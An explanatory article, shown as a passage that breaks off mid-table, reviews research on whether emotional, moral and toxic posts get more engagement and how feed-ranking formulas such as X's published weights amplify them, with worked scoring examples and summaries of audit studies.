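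Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages, following a plan they had registered in advance. They found a 15% increase in shares per moral-emotional word. They then combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated an increase of 12% per word, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. At that rate, two words imply 25% more shares, compared with 44% under the original estimate. They also found a positive effect when they used the language model GPT-3.5 to measure moral emotion.

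This makes it unlikely that the original correlation was a fluke of three topics. It doesn't answer the other half of the objection, because a correlation can recur in many datasets and still have some other cause, as the letters showed.

In a 2025 Oxford research note, an early report on unfinished work, Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the nine sets of tweets from the original study and its critics. When they used GPT-4.1-nano to identify moral content, tweets that had it got more retweets in seven of the nine sets, often two or three times as many. They contrast these figures with much smaller ones from word lists, but the two aren't comparable. The GPT figures compare whole tweets, while the word-list figures measure the difference associated with one additional word. The word-list figures also cover purely moral words for the original three topics but moral-emotional words for most of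 the others. The results support a positive correlation between moral content and retweets, but not the claim that word lists had hidden most of it.

### Changing the wording

Berger and Milkman followed their newspaper study with small experiments that tested the effect of tone by changing it for some people and not for others. In one, people read either a more or a less angry version of a musician's complaint about an airline damaging his guitar. Those who read the angrier version said they would be more likely to share it. A sadder version of a different story made people less willing to share. These experiments support the idea that emotional arousal makes people more likely to share, but they measured only what people in a laboratory said they would do.

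Upworthy, a website known for its emotional headlines, ran a much larger set of experiments. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed each to a random group of visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption*, by Claire Robertson, Nicolas Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), analysed about 105,000 of these versions, which received 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Since about 1.5% of views led to a click, one negative word added roughly 35 clicks per 100,000 views.

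Every version of a headline led to the same story, so the story's topic can't explain the difference in clicks. But editors rarely changed only one word, and the more negative headlines may also have been more specific or more intriguing. The experiments also measured clicks, not shares. Sadness increased clicks here but was linked to less sharing in the newspaper and Twitter studies, while anger, which helps predict sharing, had no clear effect on clicks.

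### Changing the mood of the feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook tested whether the emotions in 689,003 people's feeds affected what they wrote. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) described the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook used a word list to identify positive and negative posts, then randomly left out some positive posts from some users' feeds and some negative posts from others'. For comparison groups, it left out similar numbers of posts at random.

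People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny, and the largest was about one fewer positive word per thousand. People who saw fewer emotional posts of either kind also wrote less overall.

The article caused an outcry because the users didn't know they were taking part. The researchers treated Facebook's general data policy as consent, and Cornell University, where two of them had worked, said its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it. The journal later published an expression of concern, noting that the experiment might not have followed the usual principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Defenders pointed out that Facebook constantly changed its feed without asking anybody, and that publishing the results at least let outsiders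 examine them.

Critics also questioned the method, because word counts can't show whether people felt worse or merely adjusted their language, for instance by holding back a cheerful update when friends seemed unhappy. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a tiny effect on what people wrote, but weaker evidence about their feelings. It gives no evidence about whether emotional posts get more shares.

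### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), accepted for publication in the American Economic Review, describes a more recent experiment that hid toxic posts without a platform's help. In July 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people in the United States, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that might "optimize" their social media pages. The extension recorded all participants' activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen participants.

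The extension hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3, the score at which about three in ten raters would call a text toxic. Hiding it usually took less than half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap. This removed 6.6% of what the platforms would have shown and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms' recommenders apparently didn't adjust to the filtering, since the material they selected remained equally toxic for both groups.

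The January 2025 draft gives these effects of hiding toxic posts, compared with the group that saw everything:

| Daily change | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Advertisements shown | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%, borderline) | – |
| Clicks to open comments | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | – |
| Likes, posts and reposts | −0.5 (10%, borderline) | No clear change | +0.2 (borderline) |
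| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

People also consumed fewer posts on Facebook, about 16 fewer a day even counting the hidden posts as consumed. They saw fewer advertisements because they scrolled less, but they were no less likely to click on the ones they saw. At typical prices, the researchers estimated the advertising revenue lost over the six weeks at about $440 for the whole sample, or less than a dollar per person, though this would add up across billions of users.

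Much of the lost time went to competitors. Users for whom the extension hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where it didn't operate, mainly social platforms such as Reddit. The point estimates for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube add up to about 2.3 fewer minutes a day, so switching replaced roughly four fifths of the loss. A platform that reduces toxicity when its rivals don't may therefore lose users' time to them. Users didn't seem to move to their phones, since they also posted less from Twitter's mobile app.

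The change in users' own posts suggests that toxicity is contagious. The extension didn't alter what they wrote, but it hid hostile comments, so they had fewer insults to answer. The estimate covers only days when people posted, so part of the effect could come from a change in who posted or how often.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why toxicity held people's attention. They asked 4,120 people to copy out the text of social media posts. Some saw a toxic post and others a milder version, above a link to three comments. Reading the comments took time and earned no money, yet people were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open them under the toxic version, compared with an average of 34%. The effect was 9.4 points for a hateful post and 2.8 points for a profane one, though the smaller effect could have been chance.

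The researchers attribute these clicks to curiosity. People remembered the toxic and milder posts equally well, so the toxic ones hadn't simply attracted more attention. But the hateful post and its milder version differed in meaning as well as tone. The hateful post said its author hated Black people, while the milder version said "I hate Mondays", and readers may have wanted to see how others had responded to open racism.

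People rated the hateful post as less entertaining than its milder version, and they seemed to want more money to copy out similar posts. They rated the profane post as more entertaining than its milder version, and it didn't change how much money they wanted. Someone can dislike a hateful post and still be curious enough to open the comments, which a platform would record as engagement.

Hiding toxic posts doesn't necessarily make people feel better, either. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, found that hiding them for six weeks slightly worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression, while hiding the same proportion of posts at random did not. People who stopped seeing toxic posts also felt lonelier, perhaps because many of those posts came from friends or were about politics they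 cared about.

The original experiment had no group with randomly hidden posts, so some of the drop in engagement could have come from disrupting the feed. The researchers found little change in the topics people saw, which makes this less likely. Their sample was small and made up of people who used social media heavily on computers. When a more cautious calculation accounted for each person behaving similarly from day to day, the overall fall in engagement was only borderline statistically significant, but the fall on Facebook and the change in users' own toxicity remained significant.

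*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports different results from two much larger randomised experiments, with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. One filtered comments after users had reported them, and the other used a classifier to filter posts and comments in the main feed. The filters reduced how much offensive content people saw, but didn't change how much they took part, how often they visited or how much offensive content they wrote. Toxicity may matter less where people come for practical help from neighbours. Whatever the reason, the effects on Facebook and Twitter may not hold for social media in general.

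### Clicking, replying and sharing

People may click on things they wouldn't want their friends to see them share, because a click is private and a share puts their name behind the post. In the browser experiment, hiding toxic posts clearly reduced how often people opened comments, but had no clear effect on likes, posts and reposts on Twitter. The researchers suggest that people avoid public actions that might look like approval.

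That experiment counted likes, posts and reposts together, so it can't separate toxicity's effect on replies from its effect on shares. The difference matters because people often reply to object. If Ana's neighbours wrote 50 angry comments under a claim that the water was fine, a platform would count 50 engagements, even though the commenters thought the post was wrong and might never share it.

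People can also share without clicking. In experiments by McLoughlin and colleagues, participants were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading the article first. A headline can therefore get many shares but few readers, while a sad story might get many readers but few shares. The claim that emotional posts get more engagement is too vague to test without specifying the emotion and the action, such as clicking or sharing.

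### Shares already include the effect of ranking

Like R, a count of shares depends on both how many people see a post and how willing they are to share it. Suppose Ana writes a calm warning and an angry one, and 1% of viewers share each. If the feed shows the calm one to 1,000 people and the angry one to 1,200, because angry posts attract more replies, the calm one will get 10 shares and the angry one 12. The angry post gets 20% more shares, the same difference found for moral-emotional words, even though viewers were no more willing to share it. Early replies can also lead the feed to show the angry post to more people, whose shares add to the total.

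Most studies of tone have counted shares but not views, so on a ranked feed they measure the combined effect of users and the ranking software. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes a theory that includes both. According to the theory, people share moral and emotional posts to support their group, such posts attract attention, and platforms' designs strengthen both tendencies.

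For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) ran an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, replacing the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for some users. These users shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind. They were also less likely to share the toxic posts they did see, but this had a smaller effect.

Dividing shares by views corrects for differences in audience size, but a recommender may still have shown Ana's angry warning mainly to people who often share angry posts.

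## Reading a feed's ranking formula

Working through a feed's ranking formula helps explain why a recommender might show an angry warning to more people than a calm one. X is a useful example because it has published much of its code, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in January, May and August 2026. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, X withheld the weights, the numbers that set how much each user action counts, from the January release. The August release included them. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* put the new code at roughly 10 to 15 times the size of the old.

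### From candidates to a feed

X starts by gathering candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts the user doesn't, as it did in the 2025 code. It now gathers a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code. A single model then ranks both kinds together, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the introduction to the May release.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about 60 predictions per post, such as how likely this user is to copy its link or mute its author. X multiplies each one by its weight and adds up the results:

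score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X then makes several adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed. It selects 50 posts to show 35, because some will fail a final check on whether the user may see them. Twenty-six of that check's rules apply only to posts by authors the user doesn't follow, so X can show a borderline post by Ana to her followers and hide it from everyone else.

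When a user refreshes the feed within three minutes, X can reuse the candidates it has already scored. Two feeds recorded in quick succession are therefore not independent samples of the recommender's choices.

### The published weights

These are the main weights in the August 2026 code, as listed by Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*:

| Predicted action | Weight |
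|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Social Media Today gives the same figures, mostly rounded, from a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) also puts the new weight of a reply at 5, down from 13.5 in 2023.

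Weights like these go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter changed the 2023 file once, soon after publishing it. That may be why *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's CSMaP, reports that a reply is worth 27 retweets instead of 13.5. According to Mick, by early December 2026 X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed the weight of "not interested" to −55.72, while a report remained at −234.

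### A calm post and a provocative one

Suppose Ana writes two versions of her warning, and X has to decide which to place higher in one follower's feed. The follower is more likely to like the calm version and more likely to reply to the provocative one. With the August weights, and ignoring all other actions, the scores are:

| | Calm post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
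| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Points from the like (× 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Points from the reply (× 5) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The provocative post scores much higher, even though its chances of a like and a reply add up to 9% and the calm post's add up to 11%. Assuming a reply still counts 5, December's higher weight for likes would change the scores only to 0.28 for the provocative post and 0.12 for the calm one.

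The provocative post leads by 0.17 points, and the penalty for a report is 234 points multiplied by its predicted probability. A predicted chance of a report above about 0.07% (0.17/234) would therefore put the calm post first, assuming the calm post has no predicted chance of being reported. For "not interested", the threshold is about 0.4%. The order can thus depend on how well the model predicts very rare events, which outsiders can't judge from the formula.

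The later adjustments can also reverse the order. X multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75, so the provocative post would score 0.20 if it came from a stranger, which is still higher than the score of a calm post from an account the user follows. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies the same discount to replies and reposts from followed accounts, which puts them at a disadvantage against original posts.

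X's July 2026 boost for people who follow each other adds 15 to the weight of a reply to their original posts. A friend's calm post would then score 0.25 and beat the stranger's provocative one. But a provocative post by the same friend would score 1.02, so the boost would raise the ratio between the friend's provocative and calm posts from 2.7 to about 4.

When several candidate posts come from one author, X also lowers the score of each post after the first. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. A fourth provocative post from one followed account would score 0.09, just below the calm post. X also spaces out similar posts, and it can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around 15th place, whatever its score.

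### Predictions, not counts

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula's weights multiply one user's predicted chance of acting, not the number of people who have already acted, so a thousand likes on Ana's post do not add 500 points to it. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The score also varies by user, so Ana's post may score high for her neighbours, who care about the water, and low for a stranger in another country.

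An action's weight reflects both how much X values it and how rare it is, according to a comment in the code that Foreground Digital also describes. If viewers like a typical post 4% of the time and report it 0.002% of the time, the like adds 0.02 points and the report subtracts about 0.005, so the report has the smaller effect despite its much larger weight. In the table, copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like, but this doesn't mean it drives 40 times as much reach.

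Past actions still matter indirectly, because the model learns its predictions from them. The system also uses counts elsewhere. Mick reports that a post's first like and its 32nd each open another way for strangers to find it, and that early likes help decide which new posts from smaller accounts X tests on strangers. Organised reporting could also affect a post through moderation, which has separate rules.

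### When likes stand in for replies

Li and Gao argue that a weighted sum favours low-credibility sources whatever the weights are. With the 2023 weights, a 27% chance of a like was worth as much as a 1% chance of a reply, so a tweet that few people were likely to answer could still score well if enough were likely to like or retweet it. Li and Gao class likes and retweets as quick reactions because each takes one click, and replies and quotes as considered ones because people have to write something.

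One study drew on 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, those linking to low-credibility sources attracted fewer replies. On average, replies made up 33.0% of their combined replies, retweets and quotes, compared with 46.4% for tweets linking to mainstream news.

Li and Gao couldn't experiment on X, so they built a smaller ranker with the same general design as the 2023 one. It used 18 features, such as an author's follower count and a tweet's length, to predict likes, retweets, replies and quotes. In their simulation, a tweet with the median score was shown about 100 times, other tweets were shown more or less often in proportion to their scores, and simulated users reacted at the predicted rates. They then changed only the scoring rule and compared 2,500 tweets from each kind of source. As a check, they had the simulator distribute exposure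 among real tweets. Tweets from low-credibility sources got 22.1% of the exposure, close to their 20.6% share of impressions on X.

Changing the weights did little. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74% shifted exposure towards low-credibility sources. The new weights that X published in August 2026 made no clear difference and left the order of the tweets almost unchanged. According to Li and Gao, this is because new weights change how many likes it takes to replace a reply but never make replies a requirement.

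They propose a threshold that does. It multiplies a tweet's whole score by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the points the tweet gets from predicted replies and quotes:

new score = old score × 1/(1 + e^(−(points from replies and quotes − threshold)/0.5))

Suppose the threshold is 1 and two tweets each score 1.5. The first gets 1.0 of its points from replies and quotes, so its multiplier is 0.5 and its score falls to 0.75. The second gets only 0.5 from replies and quotes and the rest from likes and retweets, so its multiplier is 0.27 and its score falls to 0.40.

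In the simulation, a threshold of 1 reduced low-credibility sources' share of exposure by 5%, and a threshold of 2 reduced it by 8%. The published changes imply that this share fell from about 44% to 42% and 41%, respectively. The ranker's predicted engagement per showing rose. The top tenth of tweets stayed the same, which would make the threshold easier for a platform to accept but would also mean that it didn't affect the most prominent posts.

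Some results fit Li and Gao's explanation poorly. Setting the weights of likes and retweets to zero meant that these quick reactions could no longer substitute for other engagement, yet it achieved only 6.9% of the threshold's effect. Li and Gao's threshold lowered low-credibility tweets' average exposure, relative to mainstream tweets, by about 38 showings. A control threshold that required likes and retweets instead of replies and quotes lowered it by only about 12 fewer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from applying any threshold to tweets that already differ in how much engagement the ranker predicts.

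The study's title also overstates the results. Low-credibility tweets in the sample received on average about a third as many impressions on X as mainstream ones. Mainstream sources' lead grows in the result that Li and Gao call narrowing the gap. That may be a good outcome, but it doesn't explain why false stories would spread faster than true ones. The simulation also leaves out how users and the ranker would adapt to a new rule.

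### Are replies considered?

The threshold relies on replies being a sign of thought, but people can write a furious reply in seconds. With the 2023 weights, Ana's calm post scores 0.185 and her provocative one 0.695, nearly four times as much. A threshold of 1 would reduce the scores to 0.028 and 0.238, so the provocative post would score more than eight times as much. Li and Gao's ranker predicts higher reply rates than this example does, so the numbers would differ. But the rule always gives a larger multiplier to the post with more expected replies, even if most of those replies are insults.

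Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the reply predictor was the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts meant to provoke anger, because when people replied angrily, the feed showed them more of it. His post is quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), which covers a study in which users' replies, unlike their other engagement, tended to go to posts at odds with their own values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the feed as wrongly treating outrage as interest.

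According to Bier, X responded by giving the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. Bier's post gave no data on how X measured ragebait, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The admission about angry replies is more persuasive because it reflects badly on the company's product.

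Li and Gao also found evidence against treating replies as a sign of quality. They examined 851 tweets with Community Notes, which are corrections that X's users write and rate. Nearly all the notes marked the tweet as misleading. These tweets relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets without a note, so the threshold would have lowered them slightly less. The result was similar for 400 tweets that a language model had rated for accuracy. A misleading post may attract many replies because people are correcting it. Li and Gao therefore don't present the threshold as a way to detect misinformation.

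X may since have begun to discount some replies. Mick found that the December code checks for labels on posts that seem to fish for replies and that, according to X's description of the label, the ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts. The public code lacks the final switch for this rule, so it isn't certain that the rule is in force. If it is, it would penalise "Reply if you agree!" more reliably than a post that makes people angry without asking for anything.

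X also ranks the replies beneath a post. Moon (2026) reports in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that in July 2026 X began to favour replies from people the reader follows.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook had run into the same problem years earlier. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family, over passive viewing. He said the change would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen later gave to journalists showed that people at the company were also worried that users were commenting and posting less.

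The Wall Street Journal published the point system in September 2021. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. These points were adjusted for how close the two people were. If every reply to Ana's posts had counted as a significant comment, her calm post would have scored 0.40 and her provocative one 1.54, almost the same ratio as under Twitter's 2023 weights.

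Facebook's own researchers warned that the change had harmful effects. They reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had switched to more negative messages because those did better under the new formula. One Polish party's staff estimated that their posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These claims come from the parties themselves, and parties also have other reasons to go negative.

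One part of the formula gave extra weight to posts that the system predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health topics in 2020, after its researchers predicted that this would reduce misinformation. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other topics if it would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions.

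The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had begun counting each "angry" emoji as five likes in 2017. Company data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the emoji's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were no less active. Unlike the parties' accounts, this evidence comes from changing a weight and observing what followed. It also suggests that reweighting can help when an action, unlike a reply, is a fairly clear sign of a bad post.

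Meta rejected the idea that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the broadest accusation, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that the formula rewarded harmful posts on Facebook. The company also said that any ranking system could be exploited and that it had teams working to limit the damage. In August 2021 it announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

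### What is known about Meta and TikTok now

Meta still ranks posts by combining many predictions. Its published system cards describe the kinds of information its feeds use, but it doesn't publish current weights like X's. In January 2025 it said it would again treat political posts from followed accounts more like other posts, ranking them partly by what people like and view. The points from 2018 therefore don't show how Facebook ranks a post today.

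The most detailed public account of TikTok's formula comes from an internal document that The New York Times described in December 2021. A simplified version of the formula added up the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, plus the expected viewing time, each multiplied by a value. The structure matches X's, but the document didn't include the values. A new joint venture took over TikTok's US operation in January 2026. It said it would retrain the recommender on American users' data, which could change what the recommender selects even if the formula stayed the same.

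### What the code leaves out

The same is true of X, because the formula contains only the weights, while the predictions come from a trained model. If a differently trained model gave Ana's provocative post a 1% chance of a reply instead of 5%, the post would score 0.07 and rank below the calm one, even with the same code. A model could also predict more engagement for one political side's posts even if the code never mentioned politics. For similar reasons, *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that publishing the code can settle complaints about bias.

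The 2023 release omitted the model's learned numbers and the data behind them, as CSMaP pointed out. The August 2026 release included much more, and Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker. But an anonymous list, *What's missing*, notes that X did not publish the live model's learned numbers, the instructions it gives the AI that classifies posts, or the way it compiles each user's history. X also replaced several cutoffs for hiding posts with a dummy value. Someone running the public version can learn how the parts fit together, but can't reproduce what a particular user saw.

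The public code alone also isn't enough to tell whether X's servers run the same version. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), X's owner, Elon Musk, said in July 2026 that the company would publish its entire codebase after a security review and invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it. A match would confirm the rules, but the weights include no baseline, so researchers would still need to audit what people are shown to measure how much reach the ranking adds.

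## Measuring how much reach the ranking adds

An audit tests what a recommender shows, using either real users' feeds or artificial accounts. The result is often a single figure, such as "the ranked feed shows 50% more toxic posts". The meaning of that figure depends on what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

Expressed as a percentage, amplification is:

amplification = (exposure under the ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline − 1) × 100%

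Suppose toxic posts make up 8% of what people see in a chronological feed and 12% in a ranked one. The share rises by 4 percentage points, which is an amplification of 50% (12/8 − 1). But people may also scroll further in a ranked feed. Someone who would see 100 posts in the chronological feed, 8 of them toxic, might see 130 in the ranked one, of which 12%, or 15.6, would be toxic. Their total exposure to toxic posts would then be 95% higher (1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95).

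The 50% describes what the ranking selects, and the 95% describes what people end up seeing. When people scroll further, total exposure can rise even for posts that the ranking disfavours. For example, if the share of recipes fell from 8% to 7% while someone went from viewing 100 posts to 130, they would see 9.1 recipes instead of 8, an increase of 14%.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers studying X often use the chronological feed as a baseline because they can collect it and the ranked feed for the same person at the same moment, which keeps the person's interests and follow list constant. But the chronological feed doesn't show what X would be like without ranking, because it favours accounts that post often, and people may have found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed.

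A held-out group is a random set of users who never get the platform's ranked feed. Comparing them with everyone else captures changes in behaviour, such as scrolling further, that comparing two feeds at a single moment would miss. Only the platform can create such a group, and it can't fully isolate the people in it, because they still see posts that their friends found in ranked feeds and shared.

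Researchers can also create a neutral account that follows nobody, to see what the recommender shows by default. They then need a baseline to measure amplification. For example, if 30% of the recommended posts come from right-leaning accounts, researchers need to compare that with the share of the platform's popular posts that such accounts produce.

Amplification is particularly hard to measure for out-of-network posts because a chronological feed provides no usable baseline. Such a feed would have shown Ana's warning to a stranger only if someone the stranger followed had shared it. Otherwise, the baseline exposure is zero, and the ratio of actual to baseline exposure is undefined. The same is true of a false warning, an accurate one and a cat video, so comparison with a chronological feed can't show which of them the recommender favours among strangers' posts. The ideal comparison would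 be with all the posts the recommender could have chosen, but outsiders can't see that pool.

### Twitter's held-out users

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The team, which included Twitter employees, counted a tweet as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on their screen for half a second.

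"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" covers tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. Every major party reached more people through the ranked feed. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one in six countries, and there was no clear difference in Germany. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

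Every party gained reach, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking favoured politics. Twitter's internal tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, which would increase the reach of many kinds of tweets. The differences between parties are therefore more informative than the size of any one party's gain.

Even those differences depend on whether amplification is calculated for a whole party or for each politician. When Huszár and colleagues calculated it for each politician, they found no significant link between amplification and party. The two results are compatible because politicians in the same party often reach the same people. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 10 people in the chronological feed and 20 in the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. If both politicians reach the same people in each feed, the party's amplification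 is also 100%. If they reach the same 10 people in the chronological feed but their audiences don't overlap in the ranked one, the party's reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%. A party can therefore gain more than its rivals even if the ranking amplifies its individual politicians no more than theirs.

The team also studied about 100 million tweets that linked to US news articles. Partisan sources gained more reach from the ranking than centrist ones, and right-wing sources gained slightly more than left-wing ones, but the details depended on which organisation had rated the sources' politics.

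The study probably underestimates the effect of ranking, because held-out users saw tweets that others had found through their ranked feeds. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since X has replaced that ranking system. They cover political parties rather than harmful content, though the researchers suggested using the same method to study misinformation and hate speech.

### Anger, hostility and what users say they want

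For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranked feed without the company's help. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without having first seen them in either feed.

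Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets typically vary). Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Hostility towards either political side appeared in 46% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 38% in the chronological one, a relative increase of about 21%. People felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed.

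Comparing two feeds for the same person gives better evidence about ranking than the studies that linked emotional words to retweets. The extra anger in the ranked feed can't be due only to whom people chose to follow, but some of it could come from that feed's wider pool of posts, which included strangers' tweets.

Users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, they liked the ranked feed's tweets very slightly more (0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (0.18 standard deviations). The lower ratings for political tweets suggest that the ranking was not simply finding angry political tweets that people wanted.

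Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets according to what that person said they wanted. The resulting top ten contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed. However, most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so people may dislike hostility mainly when they are the target.

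The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users, and rating 20 tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. The study also captured each feed at a single moment. If ranking had already encouraged people to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would contain some of those tweets too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's full effect.

### Which accounts gained

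*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed these feeds to find which accounts benefited from the ranking. To correct for the sample's Democratic lean, the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Tweets from Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and the ranked feeds of 179, a 90% increase in reach. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feed, but not in the ranked one.

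Right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranking than left-leaning ones, whichever party the reader supported. This gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for whether Musk had replied to or retweeted an account, whether the account was verified, and how it posted. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained more.

The adjustment suggests why right-leaning accounts gained more reach, but they still gained it. If a ranking favors agitating accounts and one side's accounts are more agitating, that side gets more reach even if the software doesn't use political leaning. The reanalysis used the same participants and the same two weeks of data, so it doesn't independently confirm that ranking has an effect.

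### X around the 2024 US election

Two later audits of X used artificial ("sock-puppet") accounts. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) created 120 accounts and collected 9.79 million tweets from their For You feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024. They assigned 30 accounts to each of four groups: left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral. The first three groups followed only news outlets, politicians and political organisations, while the neutral accounts followed nobody. None liked, shared or replied to anything.

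More than half of the tweets shown to the accounts that followed others were out-of-network. Since these tweets had no chronological baseline, Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as the baseline instead. They counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 tweets, giving more weight to tweets near the top of the feed, and compared the result for partisan and balanced accounts:

amplification = ((exposure for partisan accounts + 1) ÷ (exposure for balanced accounts + 1) − 1) × 100%

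Adding 1 to both numbers avoids division by zero and prevents huge percentages for authors who rarely appear. An author whose exposure rises from 0.1 to 0.2 has an amplification of 9% by this formula, although the exposure has doubled.

Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more of authors who shared their politics and less of authors who didn't. Among the authors that the recommender amplified, the average increase was 37% for left-leaning accounts and 30% for right-leaning ones. Following a handful of partisan accounts was therefore enough to change which authors X recommended beyond those an account already followed.

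The neutral accounts saw more from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. This shows what a new user might have seen at the time, but not whether X gave right-leaning authors more exposure than their popularity would explain.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, published in mid-2026, describes an audit that used 1,120 accounts run by the language model GPT-4o from 5 to 28 November 2024. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with its own age, education, politics and other traits, and assigned each to 80 accounts. The model read every post, then liked it, followed the author, read the replies or moved on. Each account had four sessions a day in the For You feed and four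 in the chronological Following feed.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Approximate share of For You feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
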